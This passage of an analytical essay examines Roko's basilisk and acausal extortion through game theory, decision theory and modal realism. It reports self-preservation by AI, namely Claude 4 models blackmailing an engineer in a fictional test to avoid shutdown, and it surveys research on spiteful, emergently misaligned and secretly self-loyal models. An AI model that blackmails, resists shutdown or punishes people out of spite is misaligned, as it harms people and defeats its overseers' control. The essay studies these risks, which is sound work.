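The commenter in the later LessWrong thread called the situation among builders a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes this description for AI development in general, points out that in a prisoner's dilemma defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. The game above is not a prisoner's dilemma, because building is the worse choice when the other player refrains.

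The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a player gains by building alone. Suppose the AI gives a sole builder enough wealth to turn the loss of 1 into a gain of 2, while two builders who compete for the prize still end up at −1 each. Building is now better whether the other player refrains (2 against 0) or builds (−1 against −10). Two players who follow CDT therefore both build, and each ends up worse off than if neither had. The commenter probably had such a prize in mind, because they contrasted extortion AIs with AIs that give their builder no advantage when everyone else has stopped.

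The human players may still reason acausally about each other, and here that works against the threat. Two people who think alike may each take their own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Let *r* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma version, building has an expected value of 2 − 3*r* and refraining has an expected value of −10 × (1 − *r*). A player who follows evidential decision theory refrains if *r* is above 12/13, or about 92%, so removing acausal reasoning from the players would make this AI more likely to be built.

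### Why anyone would build this kind of AI

In both versions, the only AI that a player can build is one that punishes people. The commenter found this assumption odd. The builders could face such a dilemma only if everyone first agreed that any superintelligence they built would be an extortion AI. Coordinating on this would be difficult, especially because the result would be so unpleasant. Suppose a player thinks that the other has a 50% chance of building a superintelligence, but that it would have only a one in ten chance of being one that punishes non-builders. The chance of an extortion AI is then 5%, which is too low to make building one in response worthwhile.

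A builder who fears punishment by a rival's AI also has a better option, which is to build a superintelligence that punishes no one but arrives first and prevents the rival from finishing. DanArmak said that building the punishing AI makes sense only if one cannot avert the danger by other means, and this seems to be another means. A builder who includes the punishment must want something more from the threat, such as money from people who would not otherwise give it.

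The builders would also have to agree on which extortion AI to build. In the game, the AI spared anyone who had built one, but an AI designed to punish people who did not help *it* would punish the members of a rival project. If two projects are equally likely to finish first, a player who builds when the other does loses 1 and has an even chance of losing another 10, for an average loss of 6. The threshold then doubles to 0.2. If there are ten equally matched projects and one of them is sure to succeed, helping one reduces a player's expected punishment by only 1, which equals the loss from helping.

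In reply to such arguments, the asker in that thread suggested that Roko's argument is so famous that it may serve as a focal point, an option that people converge on without discussion because it stands out (another idea of Schelling's). But a focal point helps people who want to converge, and hardly anyone wants to converge on an AI that punishes people. An AI that punishes nobody stands out at least as much. The asker also thought that almost any AI would want to make its own existence more likely. The commenter answered that this does not imply extortion. An AI that turned to extortion for that reason would be the AI Roko described, and would need his acausal reasoning to carry out its threats.

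RowanE, in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, gave a better reason not to dismiss the possibility. Humans will build any future AI, so we know something about what it will be like, and we can't assume that every AI that wants one thing from us is balanced by another that wants the opposite. This is true, but what we know about current developers suggests that they aren't planning extortion. Conitzer quotes the website of Recursive, a company devoted to AI that designs its own successors, as promising "safe, self-improving superintelligence". That promise may be unreliable, but companies that need customers, staff and permission to operate have good reason not to threaten people with torture.

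### An AI that kills everyone

Now suppose the AI kills everybody, including whoever built it. To keep the numbers comparable, let death count as a loss of 10. Building still counts as a loss of 1, so a builder loses 11 in total. If the other player refrains, a player gets −11 by building and 0 by refraining. If the other player builds, a player gets −11 by building and −10 by refraining. Refraining is better in both cases, so neither player has a reason to build, even if they are certain that the other will.

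The commenter pointed out that an AI that kills everyone is worse than one that spares its helpers, but it should be easier to prevent, because people have no motive to help build an AI that will kill them either way.

Real designs may fall somewhere between the two. Let *f* be the probability that an AI intended for extortion goes wrong and kills everyone. A non-builder loses 10 in either case if the other player builds. A builder now has an expected loss of 1 + 10 × *f*, assuming that a second AI adds no further danger. Building is worthwhile only if:

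*q* > 0.1 + *f*

If *f* is 20%, a player should build only if the other has more than a 30% chance of building. If each AI carries its own independent 20% risk, that threshold rises to about 36%. If *f* is 90% or more, a player should not build even if the other is certain to. Doubts about whether anyone can control a superintelligence therefore weaken the extortion threat.

The commenter thought that people on the current course might well build an AI that kills everyone, and that coordination to prevent it still looked barely feasible because the danger isn't obvious to everybody. Suppose that a developer would earn 3 from building a safe AI alone, at a cost of 1, but thinks there is a probability *x* that the AI will kill everyone, which counts as a loss of 10. Building is then worth 3 × (1 − *x*) − 10 × *x* − 1, or 2 − 13*x*, which is positive when *x* is below about 15%. A developer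 who puts *x* at 5% expects to gain 1.35 and will go on building, while one who puts it at 50% expects to lose 4.5 and will call for a ban. Neither wants to die, and both would accept the same calculation.

### Agreements, inspection and law

The ordinary remedies for a dangerous technology, such as agreements, inspections and penalties, also apply to this threat. In the coordination game, an agreement not to build might be enough, because each player wants to keep it as long as the other does. Inspections only have to convince each player that the chance of the other cheating is below 10%. In the prisoner's dilemma version, each player would like to break the agreement while the other keeps it. To remove that temptation, a law would need an expected penalty above 2, or a penalty above 4 if the authorities catch half of offenders. To deter a player who is sure that the other will build, the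 expected penalty would have to be above 9. In either game, the authorities have to act before the AI is finished, because they may have no power over it afterwards.

Inspecting an AI's goals would be difficult. When RowanE mentioned helping projects that promise not to build an AI like Roko's, ChristianKl replied that it was unclear whether a project could keep such a promise. Enforcement is easier in one respect, because the builders have to publicize an extortion threat for it to work. They could do this anonymously, as criminals do when demanding ransoms, but they would also need a great deal of computing power, which is harder to hide than an identity.

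Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether developers could agree to slow down more generally. In April, Katja Grace's *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) questioned the common view that coordinating not to build more dangerous AI is incredibly hard. She noted that four of the people apparently caught up in the arms race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Such a small group ought to be able to talk to each other, although they also have investors, governments and less worried competitors to think about. In November, Conitzer mentioned a post by Anthropic, a leading developer, that encourages work on how to slow or pause the technology. He also reported the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of racing towards superintelligence.

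Conitzer describes an October meeting on AI that designs its own successors, where most participants were already worried. His working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others proposed conditions ranging from better computer security to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with human interests, and one wanted assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining very different outcomes. The meeting suggests that people who share a fear of AI may still struggle to agree on terms, but it is weak evidence about whether a treaty could work, since it was a single meeting of people with no power to bind companies or states. An agreement against extortion AIs should be easier to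 write, because it would only have to forbid one purpose that almost nobody defends.

People who cannot influence any of this can still refuse to help. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, makes the usual case for refusal, which applies here to the builders while they are deciding on the design. If they expect few people to pay, adding the punishment gains them little and makes them many enemies. Refusal does not deter the finished AI, which will punish people who refused even if the threat never brought in any money.

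## An AI that punishes without gaining anything by it

Roko's AI punishes people so that more of them will have helped it, and an AI built for extortion punishes people because its builders wanted help. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on acausal extortion imagined an AI with no such purpose and called it "Jason's Hobgoblin". Once it exists, it tortures everyone except perhaps a few people it likes. It sees who helped create it and keeps some of them as pets. The commenter specified that no acausal trade takes place.

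The Hobgoblin tortures people who refused to help and may spare those who helped, so to the people in its power it could look just like Roko's AI. But it isn't trying to influence anyone. It would treat people the same way if nobody had ever imagined such an AI, and a general policy of ignoring threats would not discourage it. As with an AI built to punish people, acausal reasoning plays no part, because the Hobgoblin acts for the enjoyment it gets at the time from being cruel and keeping pets.

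The commenter who put the chance of punishment near one in ten billion listed unlikely conditions for it, including that the AI would need anger, or some other motive unconnected with its goals, to torture people who could no longer affect anything. The asker replied that the AI needs only the logic of Roko's argument, not anger. That is true of Roko's AI, but the Hobgoblin does need such a motive, and someone has to explain where it would come from.

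### Why nobody could plan around its tastes

The Hobgoblin's inventor thought it would be crazy to change one's life to please such an AI before it existed, because nobody could understand why it liked some people and not others. The asker replied that the story had just explained this, since the AI prefers those who helped it exist. That is a fair reply to the story, but outside the story nobody knows what such an AI would like. People can work out what Roko's AI would want them to do because it wants to have existed sooner, but they can't work out an AI's tastes in the same way. Another commenter imagined one AI that tortures people for wasting time on this subject and another that rewards them for it with unlimited free ice cream.

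Having helped a cruel ruler offers little protection either. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) mentions that Stalin repeatedly turned against former comrades and friends.

Even if the Hobgoblin does prefer its helpers, helping it can be a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that it comes to exist without a particular person's help, *e* the amount by which that help raises the probability, and *s* the share of helpers it spares. Someone who refuses suffers with probability *p*, and someone who helps suffers with probability (*p* + *e*) × (1 − *s*). Helping therefore lowers a person's own risk only if:

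*e* < *ps* / (1 − *s*)

If *p* is 1% and the Hobgoblin spares one helper in a thousand, the limit is about one in 100,000. A small donor might fall below it, but an engineer whose work made the AI 0.1 percentage points more likely would be a hundred times above it, and would raise their own risk from 1% to about 1.1%. An AI that wanted help would avoid this problem by sparing every helper. The Hobgoblin has no reason to, because it doesn't care whether the arrangement attracts helpers.

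### Spite as a by-product of training

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as an intrinsic preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want. It counts vengefulness as one kind of spite. A vengeful agent values harming those it thinks have wronged it, whereas other agents may punish the same people only to get better behaviour in future. A vengeful AI would punish people for not helping to build it only if it regarded that as a wrong. It seems more likely to punish people who had tried to stop it.

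Training can produce a spiteful AI even if nobody wants one. Spite can make an agent's threats believable, as with Schelling's sadists. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver who would visibly enjoy the crash has an advantage. If developers train AIs on many games like this, they may inadvertently select the spiteful ones. But according to game-theoretic work that the Center on Long-Term Risk cites, selection does not favour spiteful preferences when the other players cannot observe them.

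Hurting others can also directly improve an AI's rank. Suppose developers keep whichever of two AIs finishes with more points. An AI that is losing by 10 to 11 can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of its rival's, and then it wins by 9 to 8. If the developers judged each AI on its own total, the same move would only lower its score by a point.

An AI that learns by imitating people may pick up their desire for revenge. A review of psychological research, quoted by the Center, found that people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. When deciding how severe a punishment should be, people pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another. The desire for revenge probably evolved because it deterred attackers, but people still feel it when revenge won't deter anyone.

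Training may also leave a harsh disposition in place because nothing ever triggers it. A group of AIs might learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. As long as this works, no AI betrays another and the punishment never happens, so training never corrects its severity. The AIs would keep this disposition after training and might apply it to conduct unlike anything they had met before. Of the Center's suggestions, this comes closest to explaining an AI that punishes people for what they did before it existed.

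Training can have effects that nobody intended. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a model that researchers had trained further on sloppy computer code. It still refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, its suggestions included enslaving humans, taking expired medication and killing one's husband. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk took part in the original study, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), and its *Model Persona Research Agenda* lists spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness among the tendencies the Center wants to study.

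Two experiments with existing language models bear more directly on spite. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), eight models each chose how to allocate points between themselves and another player. Llama-4-Maverick often reduced the other player's points and became more aggressive when it fell behind, though it later settled on a balanced option. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B reliably chose the cooperative option and cited fairness. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model with 10 points of its own watched one player divide 30 points with another. It could give up between 0 and 9 of its points to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. The study reports that models "prioritise emotion over cost" when they enforce fairness.

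Punishing the divider this way earns the model no points, so an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and maximizes its points would not give up any points to do it. Language models may do it because they learned from people, who often do the same. But this is very different from torturing people for something they failed to do long ago, because the divider had just treated someone unfairly in front of the model and only points were at stake.

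### The influence of malevolent people

An AI could also get its cruelty from particular people. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for people with very high levels of four traits: psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). They argue that such people often reach positions of power, and that some could one day control advanced AI. An obedient AI would carry out a sadistic dictator's wishes even if it were not spiteful itself. It might also inherit some of his habits, such as being more willing to make threats and carry them out.

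A malevolent person could have this influence without being a ruler. Some proposals for making AI safe rely on people to judge an AI's behaviour while it learns, and Althaus and Baumann point out that these people's characters would matter a great deal. They want tests for malevolence that a clever person can't cheat, but existing tests rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, where it is easy to lie. Buhler (2023) considers how a malevolent person's influence could leave an AI with preferences that lead to a catastrophe, and distinguishes these from milder preferences that could not cause one by themselves.

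The historical evidence concerns dictators, and Althaus and Baumann admit that their personalities are hard to separate from the instability and extremist ideologies of their times. Nobody has yet observed an AI acquiring a developer's cruelty. If one did, it might be easier to predict than the Hobgoblin, because people who knew the dictator would know something about whom he hated.

### Whether stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous

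Language models learn from huge collections of text, which include science fiction about murderous machines and discussions of Roko's argument. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most of the material about AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% of synthetic documents added, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly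 in one model's training data and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

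| Text used in training | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples had a small effect that did not spread to the held-back questions. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned answer 50% of the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence of a tendency to misbehave. The researchers also did only one training run for each condition, so part of the six-point difference might be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the drop to 9%. The results for the model that saw little text about AI do suggest that ordinary web text makes models somewhat worse.

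Tice and colleagues then trained their models further, as companies do before release, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer to the matched questions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added good examples. The model with added bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, some models that received the bad examples only late in their initial training stayed worse after this stage.

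Anthropic looked into the same question because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) propose that when a model faces a situation its safety training did not cover, it falls back on what it learned earlier about how AIs behave, mostly from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

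The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. Together these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 of the stories (30 million tokens) reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone, although the stories were not about blackmail.

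The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they believe the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments support this only indirectly. They show that good stories help, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas also greatly reduced the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether training a model on more stories about evil AI made it behave worse.

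Neither set of experiments tests whether a model would punish people for failing to help create it. Tice and colleagues list deception, power seeking and flattery among their topics, but not punishment for past conduct. The blackmail in Anthropic's scenario is an ordinary threat, since the AI could still avoid shutdown by influencing the engineer. A closer test would train two models, only one of them on documents about AIs that punish people who didn't help create them, then give both a chance to harm someone over a past refusal when it was too late to gain anything. Even a positive result would concern models far weaker than a superintelligence.

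If such an effect existed, writing about Roko's argument could make it slightly more likely that some AI would behave like the one he described. This process would be entirely causal, since people would write texts, developers would train a model on them, and the model would imitate the behavior described in them. It would not require timeless decision theory or an AI with the goal of existing sooner.

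### Outcomes and incentives

A threat requires an incentive that someone creates on purpose to change what people do. Frost kills crops that are planted too early, and farmers who know this wait to plant, but the frost is not threatening them. The Hobgoblin isn't threatening people either, even though what it does to them depends on what they did, and anyone who somehow learned its tastes might act on them.

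A vengeful AI would punish people even if it knew that the prospect of punishment could not have influenced them. Roko's AI would not, which is why it spares people who had never heard of existential risks. This difference is hard to observe because both AIs punish people after it is too late to change what they did. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks developers should prevent AIs from punishing out of a wish to harm the offender. It adds that AIs with updateless punishment policies might be desirable in principle but may be difficult to train. Developers who tried might get a vengeful AI by mistake.

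A disposition to punish can be an incentive for some agents without influencing everyone the AI later punishes. Suppose an AI became spiteful because its rivals in training gave way to it. Its spite influenced those rivals, but people who made their choices before the training began had no part in that process. If the AI later punishes these people, it is applying a habit it learned from dealing with others. Developers could protect them by training the AI differently or by not building it.

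An outcome can become an incentive if someone decides to use it as one. Builders who discovered that their AI was vengeful could advertise this to raise money. The threat would then come from the builders, even if the AI had never wanted to influence anybody.

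## An AI that is never built

Roko's AI, an AI built for extortion and the Hobgoblin can hurt people only after somebody builds them, so a ban that everyone obeyed would remove all three dangers. The commenter in the LessWrong thread who saw no essential role for acausal coordination described an agent that a ban would not stop. The commenter wrote that preventing an abstract agent's physical instances does not defeat it, because it still acts in its own abstract world, where it can examine everyone's motives and respond to them. The commenter did not think anyone should worry about such an agent. But if it could threaten people, they could not protect themselves through ordinary cause and effect.

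Mathematics offers one way to understand how an AI that no machine runs could act. In John Conway's Game of Life, simple rules determine how a pattern of filled and empty squares changes at each step. They determine what the pattern looks like after a thousand steps even if nobody ever works it out. A much larger program could describe a planet with a superintelligence on it, and its rules would likewise determine whether that superintelligence punishes anyone. The superintelligence could not read any records from Earth, so it would have to work out by reasoning alone how people here would decide.

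A person who follows causal decision theory (CDT) may have a reason to obey Roko's AI, but has none to obey an abstract agent. Nothing on Earth affects such an agent, so complying cannot make punishment less likely. The threat therefore requires acausal reasoning by the target as well as the threatener. It could work causally only if someone built the AI, which would make it a different case.

### What the threat assumes

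The threat works only if other possible worlds, or computations that nobody runs, matter in the way events on Earth do, which is far from obvious. A novelist's notes may settle that a character dies in agony, but nobody suffers because of them. Likewise, the fact that someone would suffer if a program were run may not mean that anyone suffers when it isn't.

The agent must also be able to affect something the target cares about. It cannot touch the target, so it would have to hurt somebody in its own world, such as a stranger or a person exactly like the target. The asker in the thread believed that this could matter a great deal. They preferred to think of themselves as a pattern spread through a "platonic/logical/mathematical universe" rather than as one brain in one place. On this view, one instance of a person can influence what happens to another without any causal connection between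 them. (A physical AI could also run a simulated copy of someone, but that copy would at least exist on a machine.)

### David Lewis's possible worlds

The philosopher David Lewis (1986) made the best-known case for taking other possible worlds seriously in *On the Plurality of Worlds*. His view, called modal realism, is that for every way a world could be, there is a world that is that way, and that all of these worlds are as real as ours. On this view, when people call their own world "actual", they only mean that it is the one they are in, much as "here" means wherever the speaker is. Bricker (2014), in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, recalls that other philosophers first responded with "incredulous stares", though some of them later proposed treating possible worlds as abstract objects instead.

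If Lewis was right, an AI that nobody on Earth ever builds is a real machine in some other world, and its victims really suffer. But his worlds are completely isolated. As Bricker puts it, "we can't get there from here", and nothing in one world can cause anything in another.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Adams asked why, on such a view, anyone should avoid doing evil, since every possible evil happens in some world anyway and refraining from one here doesn't reduce the total. Lewis agreed that nobody can change the total, but answered that people who want to live or to act well don't want to change it. *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism* (sordavie, 2004) quotes his explanation that wanting to live is an "egocentric" want, a want that something be true of oneself. Lewis thought it futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, but said that how you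 decide "still matters to you". Cresswell quotes him saying more bluntly of the evils of other worlds, "They aren't your evils."

Lewis did not mean that people should be selfish. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, points out that concern for one's family, one's country or everyone on one's planet would all count as egocentric in this sense. Lewis thought Adams's objection troubled only a very pure kind of utilitarian, who wants to maximize the total good wherever it occurs and whoever enjoys it.

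On Lewis's theory, therefore, the AI exists even if nobody on Earth builds it, but people have no reason to obey it. In some worlds an AI tortures a person for refusing to help, and in others a similar AI spares a similar person. No decision on Earth adds or removes any of these worlds, so obeying cannot change the total amount of torture across them. Nor does obeying protect oneself or the people nearby, because an AI in another world cannot affect them.

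Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that Lewis could have given another answer. Suppose a person can save a drowning child, and knows that a counterpart in another world will do the opposite of whatever they do. Saving the child here means that two children are saved rather than one if the counterpart saves theirs, and one rather than none if the counterpart doesn't. Saving is better either way, just as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT, such as Lewis, can therefore say that saving the child makes a difference. A person who takes only one box should find Adams's objection more worrying, because by their reasoning one child dies whatever they choose. Hill doesn't side with either.

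The same pairing undermines the threat for both kinds of reasoner. A follower of CDT has no influence over an AI in another world. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence would conclude that if they obey, their counterpart refuses and suffers the punishment instead.

The threat would return only if one outcome could be said to fill a larger share of reality than another, and if a person's choice were tied to that share. The asker described an AI's probability of existing as the proportion of the mathematical universe that contains it. Under logical decision theory, everyone who runs the same decision procedure in the same situation makes the same choice, so obeying could go with a larger share of worlds in which people obey. This is a stronger assumption than modal realism because it requires a measure over all possible worlds, and nobody has shown which measure is right.

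### Built or not built

The commenter replied that if people will probably build the AI, its physical existence is a much more serious problem than anything it does as an abstract agent. Otherwise, it is one of countless abstract agents, and there is no reason to single it out. The asker answered that they did expect someone to build it. The commenter took this as a sign that the acausal part of the argument was unnecessary.

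That seems right about the asker's own fear, but the dilemma omits probabilities that are neither high nor negligible. Someone might think the AI has a 1% chance of being built and that, if it is built, refusing to help would lead to a harm of 1,000, on a scale where the ordinary burden of helping is 1. The expected harm from the physical AI is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, more than the burden of helping. How much the abstract agent adds depends on the weight it deserves, which the commenter thought was almost none.

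### Many gods

The commenter compared the abstract agent to the God of Pascal's wager, in which believing requires little and the possible reward is infinite. The many-gods objection is that other possible gods would want something else. One might reward honest doubters and punish people who believed for the sake of a reward. If the argument works for Pascal's God, it works equally well for this one, so it supports opposite choices.

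Abstract agents are even easier to multiply, because any agent someone can describe is as good a candidate as Roko's. One commenter in the thread imagined an entity A that punishes people for trying to prevent it, and an entity B that punishes people for *not* trying to prevent A. The commenter concluded that the importance of what abstract agents do has to be divided among all of them, so each gets only a little, and that someone who managed to consider them all would behave normally.

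The demands need not cancel exactly for this to work. Let the total weight be the importance a person gives to all the abstract agents that would respond to their choice, where a harm certain to happen to the person has a weight of 1. Suppose the total is one in a million. Agents that demand help have 60% of it, agents that demand refusal have 40%, and the stake is 1,000. Helping is then worth:

0.000001 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 1,000 = 0.0002

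The ordinary cost of helping is 1, which is 5,000 times as much. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.

| Total weight | Demand help / demand refusal | Stake | Value of helping, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 60% / 40% | 1,000 | 0.0002 |
| One in a million | 100% / 0% | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| One in a hundred | 60% / 40% | 1,000 | 2 |
| One in a million | 60% / 40% | 1 trillion | 200,000 |
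| One in a million | 50.0001% / 49.9999% | 1 trillion | 2 |

In the second row all the agents agree, and helping still isn't worthwhile. The main reason is the small total weight, since disagreement only divides the result by five. This is a gap in the commenter's argument. Dividing importance among a million agents makes each one unimportant, but if 600,000 of them demand the same thing, their shares add up again.

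A better reason for a low total is that several doubtful claims must all be true. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1% chance that computations matter at all if they are never run. If they do matter, the person gives a 1% chance that a typical agent's behaviour depends on what this person chooses, and if it does, a 1% chance that the agent punishes anyone. Multiplying these gives one in a million. The figures are guesses, and someone as confident as the asker that abstract worlds matter would start from a much higher number.

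### Pascal's mugging

The last two rows of the table raise a different problem. A large enough stake makes any fixed weight significant, so even a tiny imbalance between the demands determines what to do. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later retold it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal thinks this promise is almost certainly false, but he hands over the wallet because the reward has grown faster than his doubts.

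One reply in the thread was that Pascal overlooks the possibility that the mugger is a magical being who will curse him with 1,000 quadrillion years of torture for paying. Pascal has no better reason to believe in the generous being than in the cruel one, so the two cancel. The mugger is much more likely to buy a gun with the money and come back to rob Pascal's house. This is the many-gods objection again, and with stakes this large it works only if the two possibilities balance almost perfectly, which nobody can check.

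Unlimited stakes can also prevent the calculation from giving any answer. Suppose each agent on an endless list has half the weight of the one before and a stake three times as large, and the agents alternately demand help and refusal. If the first has a weight of 1/2 and a stake of 3, helping is worth 1.5 after one agent, −0.75 after two, 2.625 after three and about −2.44 after four. The total swings more widely with each agent and never settles, so it favors neither helping nor refusing.

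One remedy is to deny that stakes can grow without limit. If nothing could be worse than a loss of 1,000, the first row of the table applies and the threat fails. Another is to make a person's confidence fall as the promised effect grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested treating it as improbable that any one person can affect an enormous number of others. If the chance of affecting *N* people is about 1/*N*, the expected number affected stays around 1 however large *N* becomes. Yudkowsky objected that someone who followed this rule would have to reject a theory that gave them such influence, even with overwhelming evidence for it. The rule also does little about threats to make one person suffer for a very long time. Nobody has found a remedy that everyone accepts, but the problem affects every expected-value calculation with unlimited stakes, including many unrelated to AI.

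### AIs that want to exist

The asker had complained in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* that the usual reasons for dismissing acausal extortion were inconclusive. The asker thought the comparison with Pascal's wager failed because people have no evidence about which god is more likely, but they can expect almost any AI to want to exist. AIs that want help should therefore far outnumber AIs that would rather not have been built.

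The asker also doubted that every goal has an equally likely opposite. Filling the universe with spherical planets of water is a simple goal, while precisely thwarting an AI that has that goal is a more complicated one. The AIs that humans might build are also a tiny fraction of all possible minds and resemble one another, so they could easily make similar demands.

This argument breaks the symmetry between wanting to exist and not wanting to, but it doesn't establish which AI to help. As another commenter put it, making one superintelligence more likely makes another less likely. Two AIs could both want to exist and hate each other, and each could torture people for helping its rival. If ten equally likely AIs had this policy, a person who helped one of them would be a target for the other nine.

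The asker replied that a slightly altered superintelligence would probably regard itself as the same being, so many apparent rivals might count as one. The commenter pointed out that if people can only alter an AI slightly, it has little reason to threaten them. The asker thought the AI would care about tiny differences in its chance of controlling the future. The commenter answered that whichever AI stood to lose from the change would then care about them too.

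The asker then suggested that all AIs without human values might form a coalition, since each would gladly trade human happiness for existing in more worlds, whatever else it wanted. The other commenter saw no natural alliance, because such AIs would probably differ from each other as much as they differ from us. AIs with roughly human values might even be the largest group, since attempts to give an AI human values all aim for similar values, while failed attempts could produce any values.

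A coalition makes most sense for general help. Paying to train more AI researchers might raise all ten AIs' chances, in which case none of them would have reason to object. But the payment would also help AIs with human values, which may not want to threaten anyone. Some agents might also punish people for giving in. One commenter compared giving in to paying the Danegeld, the money English kings gave Viking raiders, which encouraged the raiders to come back for more. The asker admitted that other AIs would have an incentive to punish people who obeyed a threat, but still thought a simple threat was more likely than a threat against those who obey it.

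An AI's chance of existing limits how much it can gain by threatening people in order to exist. With the figures used for Roko's AI, the AI gains 10,000 units by existing and loses 1 for each punishment, so a threat breaks even only if it raises the AI's chance of existing by 0.0001 per person. If that chance is below 0.0001 even with the threat in force, the threat cannot have raised it by that much.

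### Creation and incentives

The asker hoped to influence the incentives of an AI they could not prevent, and the commenter objected that its creation and its incentives are "one and the same". For an AI that cares only about being created, this is nearly right. If a person's help would raise its chance of existing by *Δ*, its gain from threatening that person is at most:

10,000 × *Δ* − 1

When *Δ* is zero, the AI loses 1 unit whatever the person does, so a threat is pointless. But a donor who could never stop an AI project might still change its chances by 0.001, which would give the AI up to 9 units to gain. If the asker meant this kind of limited influence, their position is consistent.

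Even a person with almost no influence belongs to a group of people who reason the same way. Suppose 1,000 of them could each raise the AI's chance of being built by one in a million. Together they would raise it by 0.001, which would gain the AI 10 units of value, but punishing them all would lose it 1,000. The threat benefits the AI only if it can frighten the whole group by punishing fewer than ten of them.

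An AI could have a reason to threaten someone who cannot change whether it is built, if it cares about something else that person can change, such as when it is built or how much computing power it has at first. This does not apply to an AI that nobody will ever build, whatever anyone does. No one's help can raise its chance of existing above zero, so the commenter's claim is true of it.

The commenter recommended defiance even for someone who expects the AI to arrive, partly to keep the AI from influencing the worlds where people refuse. The asker agreed in principle but said they might have to give in if the punishment were bad enough.

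### Acausal normalcy

If there are countless abstract agents, it may be better to ask what they would agree on than what any one of them wants. Andrew Critch takes this approach in the essay *Acausal normalcy*. He thinks people who worry about acausal trade focus too much on deals with a single partner, who might treat them as badly as the AI in Roko's argument would. A civilization could benefit more by working out what many others value, since all of them might then reward it. The civilization could also help decide which norms the others adopt, and could refuse some kinds of trade.

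Critch expects many of these norms to be familiar. He gives special importance to boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden, a computer firewall or a national border. A norm against crossing a boundary without consent is easy to describe, and agents with very different goals can see why others would support it. Torturing people to make them cooperate would clearly violate such a norm. One of the asker's critics similarly suggested that agents might jointly oppose extortion because carrying out threats makes the result worse for everyone.

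One reader of the essay asked why civilizations would agree on norms rather than merge all their goals into one, and suspected that most members of this "acausal economy" would be AIs that other civilizations had created by accident. Critch replied that merging goals is risky because an agent could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share, so agents would need norms about boundaries before they could merge safely. Another reader argued that humans cannot know what such agents object to. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for a reason humans haven't discovered. Powerful agents also have less need to be nice to weak ones, and might think humans have already broken the rules by how they treat animals.

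The asker accepted much of Critch's argument but feared that the norms might not protect Earth, because other civilizations might tolerate blackmail here the way people let wild animals hunt one another. Critch does not claim that the norms are strong enough to control AIs. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to the risk of human extinction.

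The norms also cannot matter much more than the agents that support them. Suppose that the norms reverse the balance in the first row of the table, so that only 20% of abstract agents demand help and 80% demand refusal. Helping is then worth −0.0006 instead of 0.0002, and both figures are negligible beside an ordinary loss of 1. People should take the possible protection from abstract agents about as seriously as the threat from them, even if that means dismissing both as too small to matter.

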